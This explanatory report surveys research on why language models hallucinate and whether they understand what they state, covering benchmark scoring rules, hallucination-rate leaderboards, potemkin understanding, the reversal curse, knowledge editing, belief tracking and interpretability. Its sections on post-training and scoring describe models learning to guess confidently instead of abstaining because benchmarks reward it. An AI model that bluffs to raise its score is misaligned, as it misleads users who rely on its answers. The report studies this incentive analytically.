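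The model may well have memorised the birthdays that its training text mentions only once. They matter because they can be used to estimate how many facts the text leaves out altogether, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher's notebook records a hundred sightings, and twenty of them are of species that appear nowhere else in it. Each of those twenty would be new to someone who had only the other ninety-nine entries, so the chance that her next sighting is a new species is roughly 20 percent. In the same way, if a fifth of the birthday mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model, and it will guess nearly all of those wrong.

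Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't help much. The bound already allows for them. People write "I don't know" when they lack a fact, and whoever wrote an obituary knew the subject's date of birth. A model that imitates the text therefore learns how often the writers abstained, which has little to do with the gaps in its own knowledge.

These results describe an idealised setting, so they need checking against trained models. Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns did this in a follow-up study. According to Kalai and colleagues, the study largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

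### Why the false sentence reads well

Almost every sentence in the training text gives evidence about word order, spelling and how a factual statement should sound, but perhaps only one gives a particular stranger's date of birth. OpenAI's post on the research compares this with sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs using millions of labelled pictures, but if the labels are the pets' birthdays, no program will learn to predict them, however good it is. Capital cities are also arbitrary in a way, but each appears so often in the training text that models rarely get one wrong.

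A single sentence can contain both general patterns and arbitrary details. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. All three are convincing titles for a dissertation in the right field. The models learned what such titles look like from thousands of real dissertations, but that doesn't help them recall this one. The fluency of a sentence is therefore almost no evidence that the model had learned the fact.

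Rarity doesn't account for every error, however. Publication titles tend to recur on personal pages, in CVs and in other people's references, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to a model poorly suited to the task. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text.

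Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes its letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and correctly answers 1. Since the two models' training data were presumably similar, the difference probably comes from the method. Longer reasoning can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as a birthday that wasn't in the training data.

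### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

So far this concerns only the pretrained model. Post-training could in principle teach it to abstain when it lacks a fact, and it does reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to the tests used to evaluate models.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability $q$ of being right, guessing earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $q$ is above zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under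 its instructions, an honest "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a passable reply with invented details could score 5 or 6.

Developers also use these scores to choose among data, architectures and training methods. To see what a cautious developer would lose, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

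| | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without | Wrong, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Calculations from the published scores show that the safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in the other. All four would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

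Two models that OpenAI had released, o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, show the same thing. In OpenAI's published figures, o4-mini gave slightly more right answers but nearly three times as many wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues reran the test for *Nature*, where they call the second model GPT-5-mini, and o4-mini was again more accurate, by 20.6 percent to 16.0. They then told both models that only right answers would count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now abstained on 1.5 percent of the questions and got 21.8 percent right, compared with 20.2 percent for o4-mini, but its errors rose to 76.7 percent, almost level with o4-mini's. The ordinary accuracy score had therefore ranked the more cautious model lower, although it could produce slightly more right answers when told to guess.

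This evidence is stronger on incentives than on causes. The safeguard experiment shows what a developer would give up by adding such safeguards, but not that developers have turned them down to avoid that loss, and Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules. Three of the four authors work or worked at OpenAI, and it is more comfortable for a company to blame the field's benchmarks than its own decision to compete on them. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half its questions while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring rules that state a penalty for errors, but whether models adjust to a stated penalty is a separate experimental question.

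### Closed-book results in autumn 2026

Some newer tests do separate wrong answers from abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a company that benchmarks AI models, covers business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) describes the earlier version, in which models answered 6,000 difficult questions without search or any other tool. The net score adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and leaves the total unchanged for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is

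$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{abstentions}} .$$

This formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get fully right, which is easy to mistake for the share of all its answers that are false. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, for instance, it had the best accuracy on the test, 57 percent, and a hallucination rate of 86 percent. It missed 43 percent of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 86 percent of those, so about 37 percent of all its responses were wrong. Applied to the *Nature* rerun of SimpleQA, the formula gives about 97 percent for o4-mini and 25 percent for GPT-5-mini.

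At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on version 1.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. Artificial Analysis gives only some of the figures in words, but the rest follow from its formulas, with small rounding errors:

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
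| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Someone who can check the answers might reasonably prefer Claude, while someone who can't would probably be better off with Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a lower hallucination rate than Carbon on Artificial Analysis's own list, at 4 percent, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate.

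A low rate doesn't necessarily indicate a lot of knowledge, either, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Rates have moved in both directions over the past year. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 percent in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Claude Opus 5 scored higher overall than its predecessor, but it answered more often when uncertain, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that its rate rose 14 points to 50 percent. OpenAI's models were slow to reflect its own researchers' advice. GPT-5.6 Sol, released well after the preprint, had a rate of 92 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026) then measured 51 percent for GPT-6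 Astra in September, with accuracy up by four points. This is evidence that a model need not always give up right answers to avoid wrong ones. All these figures come from the older set of questions. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it without having got worse.

Other tests give very different numbers. OpenAI's launch post for Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent. Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found that the company later changed the figure (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). Both the 4.2 percent and the 51 percent depend on the questions and on what the tester divides the errors by, so neither is the model's general error rate.

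Closed-book tests also don't show how a product performs when it can search the web. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, uses three-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on it from about 60 percent to about 30. On the research questions, search cut the rate of nonexistent references from 38.6 percent to 7. Claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9 percent to 29.5 but remained common. Search can supply a fact that the training text lacked, but the model still has to report the page correctly, and if the search finds nothing, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

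### How far the theory reaches

The mathematics assumes that statements have already been divided into valid ones and errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the older framework of Kalai and Vempala (2024), a fact is whatever the distribution of documents contains. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it was true. The later theory can count real falsehoods as errors, but someone outside the model has to identify them. If the training text described a consistent fictional country, the same theorems would hold for that country's birthdays.

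Other simplifications matter more in practice. Kalai and colleagues count a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like a wholly invented one, and they count harmless and dangerous mistakes the same. They also leave out context that the question doesn't state, as when someone asks about phones, means landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. But their assumption that the training text is error-free favours the model, and real text should lead to more errors.

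Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although journalists and some researchers have concluded from results like these that it is, because the inequality applies only to calibrated models. They describe a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. A good assistant should likewise depart from the calibration that pretraining produces, because it should say "I don't know" more often than the people who wrote its training text. The confidence it reports, which involves a different sense of calibration, should still be accurate.

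The database proves the point but makes a poor assistant. The preprint cites work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, on a trade-off between validity and breadth. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover all the valid ones. A model that abstains gives up some breadth. Gemini 4 Argon's 4 percent seems to reflect this trade-off. It was not among the top three on net score, which implies that it answered at most about 48 percent of the questions correctly, 20 points fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Hallucination may therefore be avoidable, but it is still unclear how much knowledge a developer has to withhold to avoid it.

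None of this settles whether a model understands the answers it gets right. The theorems apply to anything that assigns probabilities to statements, however it works internally. A person who has to guess a stranger's birthday will almost certainly be wrong too, even though she understands what a birthday is. A correct answer doesn't prove understanding either. Frequent repetition explains why a model names Paris correctly, whether it has only memorised a string of letters or could plan a trip there.

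Some failures also have little to do with missing facts. BullshitBench consists of 100 questions that sound sensible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026), GPT-5.5 objected to about 45 percent of them, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation, to about 35 percent. The right response was to recognize that the two things are unrelated, and no rare fact would have helped with that.

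The Pennsylvania deadline is like a birthday in that the exact date for 2026 may have been rare in Gemini's training text or missing from it. But if the deadline falls a week before every election, the training text contains a pattern, and a system that understood the rule could have worked out the deadline from the election date.

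## Tests of whether models can use the facts they state

A model may correctly state that applications for mail ballots close a week before the election and still give the wrong deadline for a particular year. Testers look for such failures by asking a model to apply a concept it has defined, changing one fact to see what else changes in its answers, or describing a person's situation to see whether its advice fits.

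### What an exam assumes

Developers often test models on exams written for people, such as the AP exams that American high-school students take. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, examine why a good mark on such an exam is evidence that a student understands. An examiner can't ask a student whether each possible poem is a haiku, but she doesn't need to, because people misunderstand things in regular ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake with every haiku, so one or two questions will expose it.

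To make this precise, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as definitions of the haiku and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f$ that labels each string valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation that a person might hold. A keystone set $\mathcal{S}$ is a smallest set of questions for which

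$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in \mathcal{S} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^* .$$

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. A language model might not, because its possible interpretations, $\mathcal{F}_l$, may include some that no person would hold. It could answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages. They conclude that an exam for people is a valid test of models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$. That condition is stricter than necessary, because the exam would still work if models misunderstood the concept in ways that no person does, as long as each misunderstanding led to at least one wrong answer.

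An exam that fails this condition still has some value. A model that scores 95 percent on a sample of AP questions should score about 95 percent on another sample. But that score is doubtful evidence that the model can do the other things people do with the concepts.

### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested how often this happens in seven models, most of them from 2024, using 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 concepts from game theory, and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Each model first defined the concepts. These definitions served as the keystones, and the researchers graded 94.2 percent of them correct.

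The models then had to use the concepts. In classification, a model judged whether something was an example of the concept. In generation, it wrote an example that met further requirements, such as a theme or a particular word. In editing, it changed an example to make it fit the concept or stop fitting it. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples for classification, and psychologists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

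In one failure, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of four rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when the researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it used words that didn't rhyme, and it apparently identified them as non-rhyming when asked about the result.

Suppose the first three lines of a verse end in "night", "sea" and "light", and the last must rhyme with "sea". A student who has the scheme wrong might end it with "bright", but she would defend her answer, because it fits the rule as she understands it. GPT-4o's three responses are strange because they don't fit any single rule. But people sometimes write something careless and notice when they read it over. A model that produces its answer one token at a time, with no draft, can't read it over first, so some of these errors may be slips in writing and not misunderstandings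 of rhyme.

The table gives the share of wrong answers among concepts that the model had defined correctly:

| | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |

The paper's own figures for classification are twice as high, and critics have objected to this. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates because a coin toss would get half of these yes-or-no questions right. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets $(1-k)/2$ of all the questions wrong, and doubling that gives $1-k$, the share it didn't know. The published average of 0.55 would therefore describe a model that knew 45 percent of the answers and guessed the rest. The share a model doesn't know is reasonable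 to estimate, but it isn't the share of wrong answers. The same table lists undoubled error rates for generation and editing, which makes classification look like the task with the most errors, when it had the fewest.

Each model generated only one response per concept, so the samples for generation are small. On the nine game theory concepts, Gemini 2.0 failed every time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed about twice. Some of these failures may have little to do with the concept, since a prompt could also require every number in the payoff table to be different. On the psychological biases, Claude failed none of the generation or editing tasks, so the claim that potemkins are "ubiquitous" is a little too strong.

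The classification errors also depend on how clear the right answer is. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9 percent of the game theory examples but 41 percent of the Reddit posts. Arithmetic determines whether a strategy is dominant, but the correct label for a post was the majority opinion of three psychologists about the poster's account of a quarrel.

### People who can recite a definition

A more basic objection is that people also define things they can't apply. Students memorize definitions and then fail the problems, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala divide understanding of an algorithm into levels and check their scale on undergraduate and graduate students, which would make little sense if people either understood an algorithm or didn't.

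Mancoridis and colleagues offer two replies. They give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also simulated a harder test, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly to pass. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further examples. This addresses the complaint that a definition alone is too easy, but the researchers didn't give the same tasks to people. The models' 28 percent error rate would be strikingly high if people who define a slant rhyme correctly misjudged 5 percent of examples, but close to normal if they misjudged 25 percent. The study still shows that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use the concept.

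Another of their tests checks models against their own answers, so it needs no human comparison or outside labels. The researchers asked each model to write true and false examples of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether each one was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31 percent. These rates are half the reported scores, which were doubled. A person with a mistaken but settled idea of slant rhyme would still agree with her own examples. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes a similar inconsistency, in which a model may accept "a person breathing" as plausible but reject "a dentist breathing". The model has presumably learned that dentists are people, but it doesn't use that fact when answering about breathing.

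### Facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023, is a well-known test of whether models draw consequences from facts. A model trained on a fact in one direction often can't answer a question about the same fact in the other direction. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, models can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent.

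The proper test of whether a model can reverse a fact $A\,R\,B$ is whether it can get from $B$ back to $A$ through the inverse relation $R^{-1}$. If Anna is Karl's mother, the model should be able to answer "Anna" when asked who has a son called Karl. The usual summary, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", is a little misleading. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid inference. For example, "Paris is a city" doesn't imply that a city is Paris.

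Word order may explain why models fail to reverse facts they have learned. Researchers first took this failure as a sign that models memorise strings and miss the rule behind them, but *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled facts to separate word order from the meaning of the relation, and found that order was the cause. If the training text names Anna before her son Karl, predicting the next token trains a model to produce Karl's name after Anna's, which does little to help it produce Anna's name after Karl's. When the training text contained both orders, the difference in performance between the two directions nearly disappeared. A model can therefore handle "mother" and "son" correctly and still be unable to name Karl's mother.

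Changing the training text reduces the reversal curse but does not eliminate it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small, one-billion-weight model's success rate on reversals from almost zero to 50 percent. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still lists the curse as a representative failure and notes that the remedies share the idea of showing the model facts in both directions. These experiments use small or specially trained models, so they are better evidence of why the failure happens than of how often it happens in the latest assistants. An assistant may avoid the failure for famous people simply because the web states facts about them in both directions.

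### Changing one fact and checking the rest

Researchers can also change a fact inside a model and see whether its related answers change too. Editing methods adjust the weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question, and RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark, checks what happens to related answers. If an edit moves a company's headquarters from Paris to Rome, the model should now place the company in Italy. If the edited model says that Karl is Anna's brother, it should also say that Anna is Karl's sister.

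Models edited to state a new fact usually fail to draw its consequences. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for three editing methods on 100 edits about well-known subjects. The edited models answered questions about the new fact's logical consequences correctly 19 to 26 percent of the time. On one kind of question that combines the new fact with another, they scored 26 to 50 percent, and on a second kind all three methods scored zero. With two of the methods, the edit did carry over to other wordings, and the models gave the new fact every time a question used a different name for the same subject.

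*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran the benchmark on two models that fill in missing words in any order. The models scored 33 and 50 percent on the logical consequences of edits that had worked. These scores are based on only nine and eight edits, respectively, too few to show whether this design does better.

It is hard to know how much of this failure comes from the models themselves. Editing a few weights to force one answer leaves the rest of the network as it was, which is not how people learn that a company has moved. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that putting the new fact in the prompt works better than editing weights, which gets fewer than half of the consequences right. If a model can draw the right inference from a fact in its prompt but not after an edit, at least part of the failure comes from the editing.

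### When the old answer stays true

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoid this difficulty by changing facts through ordinary further training. They invented 150 facts, including that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and taught them to eight open models using ten differently worded sentences per fact. They then tested generation, which is giving the answer when asked for the cure, and verification, which is judging a proposed answer by confirming that Hoibalbali is the cure or rejecting a wrong candidate.

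All the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, as people can recognise a name they couldn't have recalled. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

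Davidson and colleagues then rewrote the training sentences with a new answer. The models soon gave the new answer when asked for it, but still confirmed the old one when somebody proposed it. The researchers call this acceptance of both answers a "multi-verse" state.

Accepting two answers could be harmless for some facts, since a disease might have two cures. But a country has only one current president, and someone who understood that would notice the conflict. The mistake is partly understandable, because no training sentence said that the old answer had stopped being true. Real text usually leaves this out too. Web pages with the ballot deadlines of past elections stay online, and few are marked as out of date. A voter who asks whether the last election's date is the deadline could get a "yes" from a model that would give the right date if she asked when the deadline is.

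To see whether commercial models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Again the models could often verify a fact they couldn't produce, especially an older or less widely reported one. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time. When it was shown proposed scores, it accepted 80 percent of the right ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones.

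Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games, and Alice is right. GPT 5.4 accepts 80 percent of correct scores and rejects 88 percent of wrong ones, so if they ask it to judge each score separately, it accepts only Alice's about 70 percent of the time ($0.80 \times 0.88 \approx 0.70$). It accepts only Bob's 2.4 percent of the time, both about 10 percent and neither about 18 percent. Checking two candidates therefore works better than asking for the score.

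Verification is less useful when most of the proposals are already right. If a share $\alpha$ of them are wrong, the model judges correctly with probability

$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong}) .$$

Based on its figures, GPT 5.4 would judge 84 percent of proposals correctly if half were wrong, but about 81 percent if one in ten were wrong. Accepting every proposal would score 90 percent in the second case, so Davidson and colleagues subtract the score of the best such trivial strategy. An editor checking a fairly accurate article might therefore do better without a model if the facts are as obscure as old basketball scores.

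Researchers used the weekly Billboard song chart as a natural version of the updating test. They asked models whether a song had held a certain position in a given week when it hadn't. The models were more likely to wrongly agree if the song had held that position a week earlier or later than if the question named some other song from the top ten. These models could not search, but a system that finds two pages with different dates still has to judge which one is current.

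### Keeping a fact apart from a belief

A model also has to distinguish a user's false belief from the fact. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on about 13,000 questions in a study for *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Models from GPT-4o onward, released in May 2024 or later, verified true statements with 91.1 percent accuracy and false ones with 91.5 percent. But they were 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a belief the user stated in the first person when it was false than when it was true.

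In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, Zou describes a user who told ChatGPT that he believed people use only 10 percent of their brains, then asked what fraction he believed people use. ChatGPT correctly explained that the idea is a myth instead of answering "10 percent."

In ordinary conversation the correction may be welcome, but some work depends on reporting accurately what a person believes, even when the belief is false. A psychiatrist may need a record of what a patient thinks is happening to him, and a lawyer's summary of a witness statement has to report what the witness believed, even if it was wrong. An adviser also has to identify a misunderstanding before she can correct it. If a voter thinks a mail ballot in Pennsylvania only has to be postmarked by election day, telling her only the deadline to apply for one won't help much.

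The same models had little trouble with the beliefs of people other than the user. When a belief was attributed to another person, such as Mary, the newer models were only 1.6 percent less accurate if it was false than if it was true. They can evidently distinguish a belief from a fact, so an inability to do so can't fully explain their trouble with the user's false beliefs.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options yes, no and undeterminable, and varied the verb. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

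The researchers suspected that the models were instead answering whether X is true. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43 percent of responses mainly checked the fact. When the claim was false, only a quarter of these responses were correct, compared with three quarters of the rest. The researchers then tested instructions that either required or forbade fact-checking. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false claims fell from 48.3 percent to 37.2 percent when the instruction required fact-checking, and rose to 80.7 percent when it forbade it.

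One sentence in the prompt therefore removed most of the failures, which would be surprising if the models had no grasp of belief. They seem to have the ability but often follow a different habit that suits factual questions. The test is also odd, since people rarely state a belief and immediately ask whether they hold it, and a sensible person might guess that the speaker wants to know if the belief is right. Still, one answer in five was wrong even when the instructions left little room for that guess. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models, so their explanation may not fit those models as well.

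### Advice a person can act on

In all these tests the relevant fact appears in the question or in the model's training, but people who need advice often leave that fact out. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for help from people in over 80 regions. Each person's circumstances rule out the obvious solution, but the request never states the obstacle directly. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't go to her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban may tell her to apply for an emergency visa.

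The benchmark builds on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between what people have a right to do and what they are able to do. A stateless person may have the right to report a crime, but doing so could lead to detention. The requests had to contain enough clues for a reader to work out the obstacle. To check this, the researchers showed 200 of them to people from the regions concerned, who recognised the situation in 189.

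Fifteen models answered all 400 requests, and another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One score was for how well the answering model inferred the person's situation, and another was for whether the person could do what the answer recommended. The safety score covered the risk of physical harm and of punishment by family, employer or community.

| | Reading the situation | Feasible advice | Drop | Safety |
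|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 5% | 3.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 13% | 2.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 23% | 3.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 26% | 2.59 |
| LFM2-24B | 2.11 | 1.51 | 28% | 1.91 |

All fifteen models scored lower on feasibility than on reading the situation, by 24 percent on average. The errors often came from assuming that institutions work as they do in rich democracies. When a North Korean teenager asked about a suspicious device, models advised contacting the local authorities. When a child in hereditary debt bondage at a Pakistani brick kiln asked for help, they suggested mindfulness and clear communication with his father.

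The percentages may not be directly comparable because the two scores come from different rubrics, and a 4 for comprehension may not be as hard to earn as a 4 for feasibility. Nobody gave the requests to human advisers, who might also understand a situation better than they can solve it. The scores come mainly from one automated judge, which was also one of the fifteen models, although it agreed well with people from the regions and with a second judge on subsets of the answers.

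Safety improved less than feasibility. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on feasible advice and 0.09 points lower on safety. GPT-6.1 Sol's safety score was almost the same as that of Kimi K2.6, an open model whose advice was much less feasible. Iranmanesh and colleagues infer that even good advice from these models remains unsafe to follow. The scoring may explain part of this, because the judge assessed feasibility against the constraints it could find in the request but assessed safety against the full situation, including anything the request didn't reveal. A model could therefore lose safety points over a danger it had no way to infer.

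### Which gaps shrink with stronger models

The gap between reading a situation and giving advice that fits it has narrowed most clearly. In HearsayBench, it averages 30 percent for open models and 17 percent for proprietary ones, and it is nearly gone for GPT-6.1 Sol. Models have also become better at tracking other people's false beliefs. Models from before GPT-4o lost 15.5 percent of their accuracy when the other person's belief was false, while later models lost 1.6 percent.

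Reasoning models were more consistent when Mancoridis and colleagues had models judge their own examples. DeepSeek-V3's judgments contradicted its examples about 6.5 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini, both reasoning models. But R1 failed 52 percent of the editing tasks, while V3 failed 36 percent. The researchers also had each model write and answer new questions related to an exam question it had answered correctly. The model then graded its answers, some of which it had deliberately altered to contain an error. o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time, slightly more than the average of 31 percent. A model can evidently judge its own examples consistently and still have trouble using the concept. This report has no comparable rates for the models of late 2026, so the original potemkin figures are best read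 as describing models from the time of the study.

Newer models are barely better than older ones at acknowledging a user's false belief. Older models were 38.6 percent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and newer models were 34.3 percent less likely. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort, it was about as good overall at producing and verifying old facts, but it became more likely to accept any proposed answer, right or wrong. Smaller versions of the same models had wider gaps between how well they verified facts and how well they generated them. The smallest, GPT 5.4 Nano, declined to answer most open questions about obscure facts, which was sensible given how few it could answer, but it still judged proposed answers to them.

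Van Duijn and colleagues describe models' understanding in use as real but uneven and tied to the statistics of the training data. The gaps that have shrunk most are those where the model can work from information in its prompt, such as Mary's belief or the clues in a request for help. Most of the remaining gaps depend on how the model learned facts during training, or on a habit that training rewarded for other reasons, such as correcting the user. This pattern is tentative because the studies used different models and only some compared older models with newer ones. If it holds, a stronger model should be better at working out what a ballot deadline means for a particular voter, but it may still confirm an old date unless its prompt includes this year's calendar.

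## What the inside of a model shows about its knowledge

When a model confirms an outdated ballot deadline, it may not have the correct date stored, or it may have the date stored but fail to retrieve it. Both failures can produce the same answer, but researchers can sometimes tell them apart by recording every number the network computes on the way to an answer and changing those numbers to see how the answer is affected.

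### Reading a network and changing it

As a text passes through the layers, the model keeps a vector of values, called activations, for each token. The simplest way to read them is to train a probe, a small program that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations carry that information, but Millière and Buckner stress that this doesn't establish that the model uses it.

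A probe can also mislead by learning to do the task itself. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, checked for this. He trained a model on programs that steer a simple robot, and a probe could read the robot's position and direction from the activations. Jin then changed the meanings of the commands to see whether the probe would adapt. It didn't, so the information had probably come from the model.

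Researchers test whether a model uses some information by erasing or replacing the part of the activations that carries it and seeing whether the answer changes. In one study that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons made of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on relatively few texts, which often share a recognisable subject, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features raised or lowered others, then tested the result by changing the same features in the original model. This gave them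 satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe are successes. The paper is therefore good evidence that certain mechanisms exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### How a model retrieves a capital city

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that a model's feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of its weights, work like a memory. Each entry responds to a pattern in the text and makes certain next tokens more likely. A year later, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the entries behind particular facts. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until the model could no longer answer "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name tended to bring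 the answer back. They also made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by rewriting the weights of one such layer.

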